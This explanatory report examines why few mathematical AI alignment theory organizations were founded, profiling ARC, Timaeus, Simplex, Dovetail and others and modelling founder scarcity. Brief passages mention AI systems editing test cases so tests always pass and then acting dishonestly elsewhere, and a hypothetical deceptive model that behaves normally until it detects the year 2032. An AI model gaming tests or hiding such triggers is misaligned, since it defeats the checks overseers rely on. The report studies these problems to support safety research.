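# Scarcity of founders for mathematical AI alignment organizations

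## What is an alignment theory organization, and what would make founders its binding constraint?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Developers train modern AI models instead of programming them line by line, so they can observe a model's behaviour without knowing what aims it has learned. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, describes such systems as capable of goal-directed behaviour that people find hard to understand or control. Small alignment failures already occur. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI systems that edited a program's test cases so that the tests always passed, instead of solving the problem. Some systems that learned to do this in training went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to code. The larger worry is about future systems whose work is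 too complex for people to check.

An alignment theory organization is a group whose main output is mathematics or formal models about making AI systems safe, even if it also runs experiments. Researchers founded few of them between 2023 and 2025, while groups that test AI models multiplied. One proposed explanation is a shortage of people able to start theory organizations. Resolution, a large theory nonprofit launched in 2026, called the shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams "one of the bottlenecks to deploying funding" and conceded that its own recruiting might make the shortage worse.

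### What theory work consists of

Researchers evaluate a model by running it on chosen tasks and recording what it does. In an experiment, they change something about a model or its training and measure the effect. Both methods yield facts about the models and situations tested. Theorists look for reasons to expect that good behaviour will carry over to situations nobody can stage beforehand, such as a long real-world task done by a system more capable than any yet built. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors, asks applicants to its theory track to tolerate problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work". Theorists do much of this work on paper. ARC's researchers drop an algorithm once they can tell a plausible story of how it eventually fails. This lets them discard most ideas without writing code, but they risk missing methods that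 would work on real networks.

**Agent foundations** is the mathematical study of goal-directed reasoners, including how they decide, learn and trust one another. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. The proof works by questioning the agent. An experimenter offers it a choice between two incompatible goals, for example that a certain action lead to a certain outcome at most k times in a series of attempts, or more than k times. A competent agent goes for the likelier goal, so the value of k at which its choice flips gives away the probability of the outcome. If the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, on goals of up to n steps, then the estimate P̂ of a true probability P satisfies

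|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.05 when n is 201. The theorem covers every agent that meets its conditions, whatever its design or training, whereas evaluators would have to examine each agent separately. The conditions are strict, though. The environment must be finite and have fixed rules, and the agent must observe all of it and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed the last two requirements.

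Other work in the area tries to settle what to require of AI agents. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wanted agents that shut down when someone presses a button and that don't try to prevent or cause the button press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that agents not try to cause the press, since people may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Testing current models could not determine which of these two specifications is right.

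**Singular learning theory** is Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of how models such as neural networks learn. AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) describes it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep networks. Standard statistical theory assumes that different parameter settings produce different models, which is not true of neural networks. Take a toy network with two parameters, a and b, which multiplies its input by a × b, and suppose the right answer is always 0. Any setting where a or b is 0 is perfect, so the perfect settings form two lines, and the point where they cross is a singularity. Training could move b from 1 to 100 along the line a = 0 without changing any output, but a small later change in a would then shift the outputs 100 times as far as it would have with b = 1.

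An evaluation would give the same score at every point on that line. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus, an organization built around this theory, argue that internal changes without outward signs could mask dangerous misalignment. Their main tool is the local learning coefficient. Estan Ruiz, in *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment*, places it in the study of the loss landscape, the surface that gives a model's error at each parameter setting. Roughly, the coefficient measures how fast the region of almost equally good settings shrinks as one tolerates less error. Timaeus estimates it during training to find when a network reorganizes itself.

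Computational mechanics is a sub-field of physics that studies how to predict random processes (Filan 2024, *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*). Suppose a hidden machine has three internal states and emits letters that depend on its state. An observer who sees only the letters predicts best by assigning a probability to each state and updating all three after every letter. The three probabilities add up to one, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Before anyone trains a network, a theorist can draw the set of points that a perfect predictor would visit, which is often a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on data from such machines and found the predicted shape in the numbers that pass from layer to layer.

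That experiment tested a prediction derived in advance, whereas an exploratory study would start from the network and search it for patterns. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures* (2025) combines the theory of what an optimal predictor must represent with an account of how transformers approximate it. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) examines whether language models develop similar shapes when trained on ordinary text, which isn't generated by a known machine.

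**Heuristic arguments** are estimates of a network's behaviour that researchers deduce from its internal structure, with less rigour than a proof and without relying on a sample of its outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions to hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples, or some 30,000 years at a million tests a second. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the three, using about three million samples in all.

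ARC calls the example simplistic. It expects real explanations to be as large as the network and perhaps unreadable to humans, with an algorithm to turn them into estimates. An evaluation, by contrast, is a form of sampling. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of ordinary tests in 2026 would expose this failure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes ARC's eventual plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small.

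**Complexity-theoretic debate** concerns rules under which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges only a small piece of the argument. The guarantees come from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. In an example from Li and colleagues, an AI called Alice defends a claim that counts as true if most papers in a field are correct and support it. She says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has lied about at least one sixth of the papers. Her opponent Bob picks at random from the papers she listed as supporting the claim, and each pick has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of exposing a lie. After 16 independent picks, the chance that he has found no lie is at most about 1%.

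If Alice had claimed that 50 of the 99 papers supported her, one false entry would have overturned the majority, and Bob would have had to check all 50. The rules therefore let him win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. The result is relative to human judgement, which they model as an oracle, and it covers only claims that can be broken down in a stable way. An experiment on current models could show whether particular debaters become more honest, but it could not establish the result for all possible opponents. Theoretical work can also contain errors. The main theorem in an early preprint of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) relied on a faulty definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun, who are now among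 the paper's co-authors, found the fault and repaired it.

### Why an organization matters

Theory does not strictly need organizations of its own. Richens and his co-authors work at Google DeepMind, and Li and colleagues work at DeepMind and two American universities. A field with few theory organizations could therefore still produce theorems, so the number of organizations does not measure how much theory is being done.

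An organization's main advantage is that it can pay several people to work on connected problems for years. Timaeus, for example, advertised full-time posts at $70,000 to $140,000 a year and said it intended to sponsor visas. A lone researcher on a personal grant usually cannot hire anyone. A professor can, but mostly into fixed-term doctoral and postdoctoral posts, and the work has to earn credit within an academic discipline. Newcomers also need someone to give them a problem to work on. The organizers of a University of Sydney programme on the mathematics of AI safety wrote that many mathematicians want to contribute but lack a clear entry point. When Timaeus launched, it planned to offer research training, online seminars and academic outreach alongside its own research.

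Resolution stresses the benefit of shared direction. Debate, for instance, is of little use if training never reaches the honest equilibrium that its theorems describe, and finding out whether it does requires specialists in both learning theory and game theory. If these specialists work in separate groups and exchange ideas every six months, they will have few exchanges before superintelligence arrives, assuming it arrives within a few years. A large organization can also spread the cost of the security that AI companies may demand before sharing unreleased models. Resolution made this case while recruiting and raising money, but it also acknowledges that small teams have advantages, including focus and easier coordination.

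### A model of the binding constraint

A binding constraint is the input of which one more unit would produce more organizations, when more of the other inputs would not. Suppose that every new theory organization needs three things. The first is a founding team, meaning people who between them supply research direction, fundraising and management. It also needs start-up money and a research agenda, a stated programme of connected problems that could occupy several researchers for years. Let T be the number of founding teams available in a year, B the budget for new theory organizations, C the cost of starting one, and A the number of agendas that nobody has yet built an organization around. The number of new organizations is then

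N = min(T, B/C, A).

The numbers below are invented. There are three teams, a budget of $20 million, a cost of $2 million per organization and five agendas.

| Change | Teams (T) | Organizations the budget covers (B/C) | Agendas (A) | New organizations (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Double the teams | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Double the budget | 3 | 20 | 5 | 3 |
| Double the agendas | 3 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

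Founders are the binding constraint in this example because a fourth team would mean a fourth organization, while a second $20 million would only raise the unspent sum from $14 million to $34 million. Doubling the teams to six would yield only five organizations, because there are only five agendas. The binding constraint is the resource with none left over. With three teams, every team is used, but $14 million and two agendas are not. If the budget were $4 million, money would be the constraint, since funding two organizations would use all of it and leave one team unfunded.

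The model's main weakness is that it treats the inputs as independent, when money can increase the supply of founders after a delay. Suppose funders spent half of the idle $14 million on research posts for mathematicians, and two more founding teams emerged three years later. This year's total would stay at three, but the total three years later would be five, given the same yearly budget and five open agendas. Founders would then be the binding constraint over one year, and money would be the binding constraint over three. The Alignment Project, a £15 million fund, had a similar aim. Irving (2025) wrote in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* that it was meant to increase the number of theory experts working on safety, including people new to the subject.

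Teams and agendas also overlap, since a researcher with a programme of problems may be the natural founder. Agendas are hard to count, too. *Our research agenda*, a list of open problems in agent foundations, warns that the problems lack well-defined success criteria, so funders can disagree about whether a given list amounts to a programme. C can also vary with hiring and compute needs. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $108 million outright and made the other $52 million conditional on hiring success and compute needs. One organization on that scale would cost eight times the invented budget.

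### Four explanations and their predictions

Each explanation for the small number of theory organizations implies a different pattern of leftovers.

| Explanation | Unfunded teams | Unspent money | Rejected applicants to training programmes | Response to new funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few founders | Few credible teams go without money | Money open to theory sits idle or moves slowly | Few could have led an organization | Existing groups grow and compete for the same people; new ones appear only after a delay |
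| Too little money for theory | Several credible teams with agendas fail to raise funds | None for theory, though other fields may have some | Programmes turn away strong theorists for want of paid places | New organizations appear within months |
| Training that leaned empirical | Few theory teams form; empirical teams are plentiful | Theory money sits idle while empirical groups spend theirs | Programmes turn away strong mathematicians or steer them into experiments | Little happens until theory training expands, then founders follow |
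| Too few agendas | Able people seek funding without a convincing programme | Money sits idle for want of convincing proposals | Strong mathematicians fail to find mentors with suitable problems | Money flows to the few established agendas |

More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, training that emphasized empirical work may have caused a shortage of founders. Unspent money would be evidence against a lack of funds, but it would not help distinguish between the other three explanations. A funder's refusal is also ambiguous, because the funder may be short of money or may have a low opinion of the team.

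Rejected applicants are the hardest evidence to interpret. A postdoctoral researcher in integrable systems, a branch of mathematics, who wrote the post *ARC's research agenda* applied to work with ARC through the autumn 2026 MATS theory track, reached the second round and was rejected. The programme may have had too few paid places, its selectors may have undervalued mathematicians, or its mentors may have had no suitable problem to offer. Other candidates may also have been stronger.

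## Which theory organizations were founded, and by whom?

Between 2021 and the end of 2025, nine people started five groups that fit the definition of an alignment theory organization. Four of the groups date from 2023 or 2024. Several of Timaeus's leaders helped start Resolution in June 2026. The table covers only groups whose founders and starting dates are on public record, so the true number may be higher.

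| Organization and start | Founders and their mathematical training | Earlier alignment work | Management | Latest known size and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, April 2021 | Paul Christiano: doctorate in statistical learning theory | Ran OpenAI's language model alignment team | Christiano, as executive director | Two researchers in early 2022; still taking applicants in 2026 |
| Orthogonal, 2023 | Tamsin Leake: training unknown | Independent research on a grant | Leake, who was looking for help with it | "Several" researchers intending to join in 2023; later status unclear |
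| Timaeus, October 2023 | Daniel Murfet: professional mathematician. Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden: master's degrees in theoretical physics. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel: background in mathematics | Hoogland: MATS and a university safety lab | Hoogland as executive director, van Wingerden for operations and finances | Hubs in three cities; four of its staff co-founded Resolution in 2026 |
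| Simplex, 2024 | Paul Riechers: doctorate in theoretical physics. Adam Shai: doctorate in neuroscience | Riechers: MATS. Shai: PIBBSS affiliate | Division between the two founders unclear | Growing team, hiring in the Bay Area and London in early 2026 |
| Dovetail, 2024 | Alex Altair: teaching himself graduate mathematics | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and MATS | Altair, later with Alfred Harwood | Two leaders and a planned four to six others in 2025; recruiting in 2026 |
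| Resolution, June 2026 | Geoffrey Irving, Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden, Marco Cozzi, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau: mixed | Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute | Division of roles unclear | Hiring in 2026 |

### ARC and Orthogonal

Paul Christiano started ARC alone. In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) wrote that he was working full-time on a new nonprofit for intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. His MATS mentor profile, *Paul Christiano*, lists a doctorate in statistical learning theory from UC Berkeley and an earlier job as head of OpenAI's language model alignment team. He could therefore set the research direction himself, and he had already managed researchers.

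The Alignment Research Center (ARC) grew slowly at first. In early 2022, *ARC is hiring!* listed two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu, and a plan to hire one or two more. ARC had already published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on how to make an AI system honestly communicate what it knows, which applicants could read to learn what the work was like.

ARC also had a project for testing AI models, ARC Evals, which split off in 2023 and became METR, an independent organization that evaluates what AI agents can do. *What is the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s research agenda?* mentions the split. ARC, the oldest theory organization in the table, therefore produced a new evaluation organization during the years when few new theory groups appeared.

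Orthogonal also had a single founder, Tamsin Leake, but she started from a weaker position. She had been doing alignment research on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers. In 2023 she announced that "we are putting together Orthogonal", a nonprofit for agent foundations based in Europe. Its main agenda was QACI, her proposal for stating an AI's goal entirely in mathematics, meant to stay safe even if a superintelligence pursued it. She expected significant progress within months to years.

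The announcement gives a fairly complete inventory of what Orthogonal had and what it needed:

- It had an agenda, and Leake asked prospective researchers to study it before getting in touch.
- Several researchers intended to work full-time, and several more were considering it.
- It was looking for funding. If enough came, Leake hoped to run a fellowship in which newcomers could work beside the existing researchers to test their fit.
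- It might also want people to help with engineering, management and operations.

Because some findings might help people build more powerful AI, Leake considered unlisted posts a reasonable default for sharing work outside the group. Restricting publication this way gives outsiders less to judge a young organization by. She also wanted to stay in contact with MIRI, an older nonprofit where much of agent foundations began, because she largely shared its view of the risk.

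It is unclear whether Orthogonal raised the money, ran the fellowship or still operates. The announcement is good evidence that in 2023 a founder who had an agenda and interested researchers lacked money and managers. It doesn't show which shortage mattered more, and a funder might have doubted the agenda itself. The table includes Orthogonal as an attempt to start an organization, but a count of groups with a confirmed record of research would exclude it.

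### Timaeus

Timaeus launched in the same year with four people, who split among themselves the work that Leake was trying to find people for. Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, was an expert in singular learning theory, algebraic geometry and mathematical logic. He already ran an academic research group, and Timaeus named five of the university's doctoral students among its collaborators at launch. Hoogland earned a master's degree in theoretical physics at the University of Amsterdam, then co-founded a health-technology startup before moving into AI safety.

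The organization took shape over roughly a year:

1. Hoogland joined the third MATS programme and its extension, where he worked under Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, in a group that studied deceptive AI. He was also a research assistant in David Krueger's university lab.
2. According to MATS, he became interested during the programme in how AI systems develop in the course of training.
3. He helped to organize a conference on singular learning theory and alignment, held in Berkeley in June and July 2023. Planning for Timaeus began that June.
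4. Murfet and his collaborators produced papers that year on the learning coefficient and on abrupt changes during training. These gave the new group results to point to before it had an office or a staff.
5. A retreat in Amsterdam followed in September. In October the team announced Timaeus with a first grant of $142,000, and it had just finished a round of hiring research assistants.

Timaeus's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum lists Murfet in the core team as research director. The version on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears, places him outside the core team, as the person who had established the agenda to which the others were contributing. Either way, he provided the mathematics and the direction. Hoogland was executive director. Van Wingerden, who had the same master's degree as Hoogland and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic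 trading firm, ran operations and finances. Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, handled strategy and outreach. Another nonprofit, Ashgro, acted as fiscal sponsor, holding the group's money so that it did not have to set up its own charity immediately.

MATS gives Hoogland a larger role in the agenda's origin, tracing developmental interpretability (the study of how structure forms in a network during training) to conferences he helped organize. Murfet could still have supplied the mathematical programme that the conferences brought people to. But both accounts come from organizations describing their own success, so neither can settle how much each person mattered.

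In a comment under the LessWrong announcement, a writer who was evidently Murfet said that he had plenty of experience supervising students and running a research group, but that building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem". He asked for contacts who had run research groups spread over several places, started research organizations in biology, or balanced fundamental research with product development in one institution. Colleagues at Melbourne could advise him on only part of this, because Timaeus was not a purely academic body. He did not think that his research agenda, students and publications had prepared him to run an organization, though he had partners who could do much of that work.

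Roles at Timaeus changed as it grew. A later job advertisement lists van Wingerden as director of engineering, with research engineers reporting to him and research scientists to Murfet. By then Timaeus had hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. Gietelink Oldenziel turned to Iliad, a series of conferences and courses on the mathematics of alignment. In June 2026 Murfet, who had left a tenured post for Timaeus, co-founded Resolution, first named Sequent, with Hoogland, van Wingerden, Cozzi and three people from the UK AI Security Institute. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, describes the new nonprofit as the two groups joining forces. Some of the people in the table's last row therefore also appear in the Timaeus row, and Resolution added fewer new founders than its size suggests.

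### Simplex

Timaeus brought together a mathematician's agenda and people who could build an organization around it. Simplex began with two academics who each knew half of what the research needed. Riechers first encountered computational mechanics around 2005 as an undergraduate at UC Davis, where he was taught by Jim Crutchfield, one of its main developers. He later earned his doctorate in Crutchfield's group and, according to MATS, spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore. Neural networks did not appeal to him. He told Filan that around 2016 people in the group saw them as unprincipled, with researchers cramming data into an architecture they didn't understand.

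Shai was a neuroscientist who trained rats on simple visual tasks. He had come across a paper on computational mechanics about eight years before and discussed it with his colleagues, but never found a way to use it. In late 2022, about a week after ChatGPT came out, he was talking to it while running his experiments. Its abilities shocked him, because he had assumed that intelligent behaviour depended on details of the brain that networks like ChatGPT's lack, such as recurrence, in which a network's activity feeds back into itself.

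Gietelink Oldenziel connected Riechers and Shai. He met Shai at a rationality community event, which Shai attended uninvited, and they began discussing whether computational mechanics could apply to neural networks. Later he sent Riechers an unsolicited message saying that the theory was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought this sounded crazy. He objected that computational mechanics is about processes that unfold in time, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. Shai had independently raised the same objection. After more discussion, Riechers decided that the relevant process was the way a model's internal state changes as it processes a text.

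Riechers and Shai then began working together, along with Gietelink Oldenziel and Sarah Marzen, another researcher who knew the theory. Shai explained the details of transformers to Riechers, but said he lacked the mathematical ability to grasp all of computational mechanics. Neither could easily have carried out the programme alone.

Both were still in academia. Riechers was about to accept a position in Spain that would have led to tenure, but the side project was going well and he decided he had to dedicate himself to it. He asked people at Google and elsewhere how he could contribute. Some suggested MATS but warned that it might be too junior for him. He joined in early 2024 and found it useful for learning about machine learning from people who understood it. Shai spent six months as an affiliate of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, and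 credited it with helping both of them start the organization.

Simplex dates its founding to 2024. By early 2026 it was hiring research scientists in the Bay Area and London. According to the Astera Institute's *AI Safety*, it had also become the largest AI safety effort the institute supported. Riechers had previously co-founded the Beyond Institute for Theoretical Science.

The history of Simplex suggests that a theory organization may not need one rare person who combines mathematics, alignment knowledge and managerial ability. Riechers had known the relevant mathematics for more than fifteen years but didn't think he had anything to contribute to AI safety until someone persuaded him of the connection and introduced him to a partner who understood neural networks. If his case is typical, some apparently missing founders are mathematicians whom nobody has approached. But such introductions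 were also scarce. Gietelink Oldenziel helped to start Timaeus and brought the founders of Simplex together, so two of the four groups founded in 2023 and 2024 depended partly on one person. Filan remarked on his podcast that this was the second episode in which an email from Gietelink Oldenziel had played a crucial role.

### Groups at the edge of the definition

Alex Altair started Dovetail, an agent foundations group that he did not at first consider "an actual org", meaning one with enough money to employ people full-time for at least a year. He had been around the AI risk community since about 2010, had been a MIRI fellow and had taken part in MATS. In September 2024, after leading a similar volunteer project, he advertised a paid fellowship in agent foundations. According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, he received 14 applications, interviewed four people and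 accepted three, and a fourth fellow carried over from the earlier project. The fellows worked about 1,000 hours in total, on a grant of $60,000. Altair invented the name and built a website to give the group an identity based on its agenda, separate from his own.

By his own account, Altair was teaching himself the graduate mathematics curriculum while he led the group, and he could hold his own in technical conversations. But in three years of research he had not produced a result, and he could not keep up with four people's technical projects, even projects he had assigned. He turned away some applicants because their mathematics was too weak and others because they were too advanced, in mathematics or in their careers, for him to help. He thought he was a reasonably good fit for leading researchers and considered giving up his own research to do only that.

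The fellows took about three months to get up to speed, which was the planned length of the fellowship. They wrote explanations of existing work and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Altair compared this with projects of similar length in which someone forms a hypothesis, trains a small model and analyses the outcome. Such projects often lead to a coherent paper even if the experiment fails. A theory group therefore has less to show a funder after its first season, even when it is doing well.

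Dovetail grew in 2025. After winning a grant from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British funding body, it advertised a ten-week fellowship that might turn into a year of full-time work. Altair and Alfred Harwood would lead roughly four to six others. Santiago Cifuentes, who later extended the theorem on agents and world models, became a fellow that November. *Research Fellowship (2026)*, an advertisement with a May 2026 deadline, shows that Dovetail was still recruiting.

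The theorist Vanessa Kosoy has her own agenda, a mathematical theory of agents that learn, which Petillo introduces for beginners in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*. Researchers who follow the agenda can get support from a fiscally sponsored project, the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*. The table omits the project because its founder and starting date are unclear. Still, the project shows that an agenda can attract researchers and resources without its author founding a well-known organization.

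### Comparison with evaluation and other empirical groups

A fair comparison would draw theory groups and empirical groups from the same source. The table comes from a deliberate search for theory organizations, so comparing it with a casual list of evaluators would make theory look more common than it is. The alumni page on the MATS website is a rough alternative, because it mentions organizations of all kinds that alumni founded or were hired by.

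Among organizations founded between 2023 and 2025, the page mentions one theory group, Timaeus, and at least five groups that mainly test or experiment on AI models. Apollo Research and METR evaluate models, PRISM Eval and Haize Labs attack them to find weaknesses, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. This five-to-one ratio is only a rough indication, since MATS chose whom to feature in order to attract applicants and most of its fellows do empirical work. The page also omits some groups of both kinds, including the theory group Simplex, even though Riechers was a fellow.

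The featured founders also had different kinds of careers. Marius Hobbhahn, who started Apollo Research, had a doctorate in machine learning. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had no academic background, evaluated GPT-4 before its release as a contractor for METR and then co-founded PRISM Eval. An empirical founder could evidently go from a training programme to contract work and then to a company within a few years, but none of the nine theory founders took a comparable route.

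More surprisingly, Thomas Larsen left MIRI to found the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety legislation. He had been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty that Kosoy helped to develop, because he liked mathematics. At MATS he worked with John Wentworth and Nate Soares, both known for theoretical work on alignment, and he continued at MIRI. He was interested in mathematics, knew the alignment problem and was willing to start something, but he used these strengths outside theory. One career cannot establish a pattern, but his shows that theory founders could be scarce because suitable people prefer other work, even if the field contains enough of them.

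The number of theory organizations depends heavily on the categories used. MATS divides its fellows into seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, governance, security and one for founders. It also labels its mentors by subject. Simplex's only label is "interpretability", the study of what happens inside a network. MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* lists labels including interpretability, red-teaming and deception, but not theory. Of the three organizations, only ARC's founder has "Theoretical Alignment and Formal Methods" among his subjects. Counting by these labels would therefore give one theory organization, instead of the three found using this report's definition.

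Timaeus and Simplex are hard to place in any census that assigns each organization to one category, because both derive predictions from mathematics and test them on networks. Counting organizations also gives Dovetail, with a handful of part-time fellows, the same weight as a company with dozens of engineers. Counting staff would avoid that, but it would widen the gap between theory and empirical work, and it would mostly measure how many people each kind of research needs. Neither method counts theorists at universities or AI companies.

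### What the founders had in common

The nine founders of the five groups started between 2021 and 2025 had less in common than one might expect.

| Characteristic | Number of founders | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics or physics | 2 of 9 | Murfet, Riechers |
| Doctorate in another subject | 2 of 9 | Christiano, Shai |
| Took part in MATS | 3 of 9 | Hoogland, Riechers, Altair |
| Had led a team, company or institute | 6 of 9 | Christiano, Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden, Riechers, Altair |

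Most of the founders had no doctorate in mathematics or physics when they started. At least two did. Leake's training is unknown, and the count would be three if statistical learning theory counted as mathematics. One expert was enough to set the mathematical direction of Timaeus, while master's-level physicists ran the organization. A founding team therefore needs access to deep mathematics, but most of its members don't need that expertise themselves.

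Of the five groups, ARC, Orthogonal and Dovetail each had a single founder. The other two, Timaeus and Simplex, grew into organizations with staff in several cities, and each had a research leader with a doctorate and at least one founder who had run something before. This fits the idea that complete founding teams are scarce. But a promising agenda also attracts partners and funders, so Leake and Altair may instead have worked alone because fewer people believed in their programmes. Five cases are too few to tell the two explanations apart, and ARC shows that a single founder with a strong enough background could manage without cofounders.

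Training programmes helped three groups in different ways. Hoogland found his research interest at MATS. Riechers already had an agenda and a partner, and went there to learn about machine learning. Hobbhahn thinks Apollo Research would almost certainly not exist without MATS, because the programme let its founders get to know and trust one another before committing to anything. None of the theory groups clearly found its founding team that way.

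MATS says it has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021. Three of them are among the theory founders, or about one in 175. Most of the fellows never intended to do theory, so the ratio is weak evidence about how well the programme produces founders. But it suggests that a general expansion of such programmes would produce few new theory organizations if the proportions stayed the same.

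### The attempts that left no trace

The table leaves out everyone who tried to start an organization and failed. In the model of the binding constraint, it gives N, the number of new organizations, while the explanation based on founders is about T, the number of teams available. If four teams succeeded in starting theory organizations in 2023 and 2024, the table would have the same four rows whether six teams had tried or forty. Founders would have been scarce if only six had tried, but plentiful if forty had, in which case a lack of money or convincing agendas would have held the rest back.

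The comparison of successful and struggling founders has the same gap. Six of the nine founders had led a team, company or institute, but the unsuccessful applicants may have had just as much leadership experience. To find out whether such experience helps, one would need to know how often people with it tried and failed. Rejected grant applications would be the best source, but funders rarely publish them.

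A failed organization is easier to find if its founder announced it early, as Leake did with Orthogonal while she was still looking for money and staff. A founder who waited for a grant before announcing anything, and never got one, would have left no public record, and neither would someone who never applied. If Riechers had taken the job in Spain, he would have been a physicist at a European university, and nobody would have counted him as a missing founder.

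## Why might people able to found a theory organization be rare?

Founding a theory organization takes mathematical depth, alignment context (working knowledge of the alignment problem and past attempts on it) and willingness to run an organization. Each of these traits is uncommon, so people with all three should be very rare. The case for scarcity rests mostly on this reasoning, because nobody can count the people who could have started a theory organization but never tried.

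Besides ambition, a founder needs to be willing to appoint a board, meet the legal requirements for taking donations and employing people, keep raising money, and manage staff. A mathematician who takes this on will have less time for mathematics. Resolution reasons similarly about research staff. It wants people with the right combination of taste, context and ambition, and thinks only a small number are well placed to do the work.

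### The argument in numbers

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 20,000 people might plausibly work on AI safety. Of these, 5% know enough mathematics to lead a theory programme, 10% have alignment context, and 5% are willing and able to run an organization. That gives 1,000 mathematicians, 2,000 people who know the problem and 1,000 organizers. Suppose also that the traits are independent, so that having one makes a person neither more nor less likely to have another. The number of people with all three is then

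20,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5.

These five are the total number of potential founders, not the number who appear each year. Once each has founded an organization, there will be no more until someone else acquires a trait they lacked.

The result depends heavily on the three guessed percentages. If all three were doubled, 40 people would qualify, and if all three were halved, the expected number would be less than one. Nobody has measured the real percentages, and the traits are matters of degree, so the estimate cannot establish whether the true number is closer to one or to 40.

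The number of founders also depends on whether the traits are correlated. In the example, 100 people have both the mathematics and the alignment context, and five of them would run an organization if the traits were independent. If people who enjoy abstract work tend to dislike management, perhaps only 1% would, which leaves one founder. There would still be 1,000 organizers, but almost all of them would lack the mathematics, the context or both. The correlation could also be positive, because someone who studies alignment out of worry about AI may be more willing than most to give up a secure job. If 10% of the hundred felt that way, there would be ten founders.

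All of this assumes that one person must have every trait. If a research lead with mathematics and context can instead team up with an organizer, the limit is 100 teams even in the pessimistic case, because one of the 100 research leads could work alone and the other 99 could look for partners among the other 999 organizers. If three co-founders can bring one trait each, the limit rises to 1,000, because each team needs its own mathematician and its own organizer.

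| Assumption | Possible founders or teams |
|---|---|
| One founder, independent traits | 5 |
| One founder, willingness at 1% among mathematicians with context | 1 |
| A research lead with mathematics and context, plus an organizer if needed | up to 100 |
| Two or three co-founders who share out the traits in any way | up to 1,000 |

If shares m, c and w of a population P each have one of three required traits, and the traits are independent, then P × m × c × w people could found an organization alone. For teams of three in which each member supplies one trait, the limit is P × min(m, c, w) teams. The argument that founders are rare relies on multiplying small fractions together, but that multiplication isn't needed when the traits can come from different people.

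The number of real teams would fall far short of these limits. Suppose that 20 of the 99 research leads would join a new organization, and that a quarter of those 20 find a partner they trust. That makes five pairs and one solo founder, or six teams. This is still six times as many organizations as with solo founders only, and the main constraints are now introductions and appetite for risk. Introducing two people can take an afternoon, far less than the years it takes to acquire mathematical depth. Timaeus divided research direction and management among several people, which shows that such teams can form.

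Splitting the traits three ways is harder to defend. It takes alignment context to tell which theorems would help and mathematical knowledge to tell which are within reach, so at least one founder probably needs a good deal of both. That makes the limit of 100 a better guide than the limit of 1,000.

### Kidd's case that the field discourages founders

The fall from five founders to one depended on a negative correlation, and Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that one exists. He thinks the people most alert to catastrophic risks from AI tend to be sceptical, cautious and focused on theory, while founders have to win over investors and release early versions of products, which suits a different temperament. By a focus on theory Kidd appears to mean a style of thought, not mathematical research in particular. His claim is therefore that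 people with more alignment context are less willing to found organizations, and it would apply to many people who run experiments too.

Kidd also argues that capable people usually do better by becoming researchers than by founding an organization, because research posts often bring higher status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers. He traces these incentives to effective altruism and rationalism, the movements that popularized AI safety. Their founders were largely academics and technologists working as individuals, and he argues that these communities admire a lone researcher with an original idea more than someone who can build and direct a research team. He adds that funders have held back the growth of young organizations, sometimes deliberately. He thinks Timaeus is among the groups that get too little attention.

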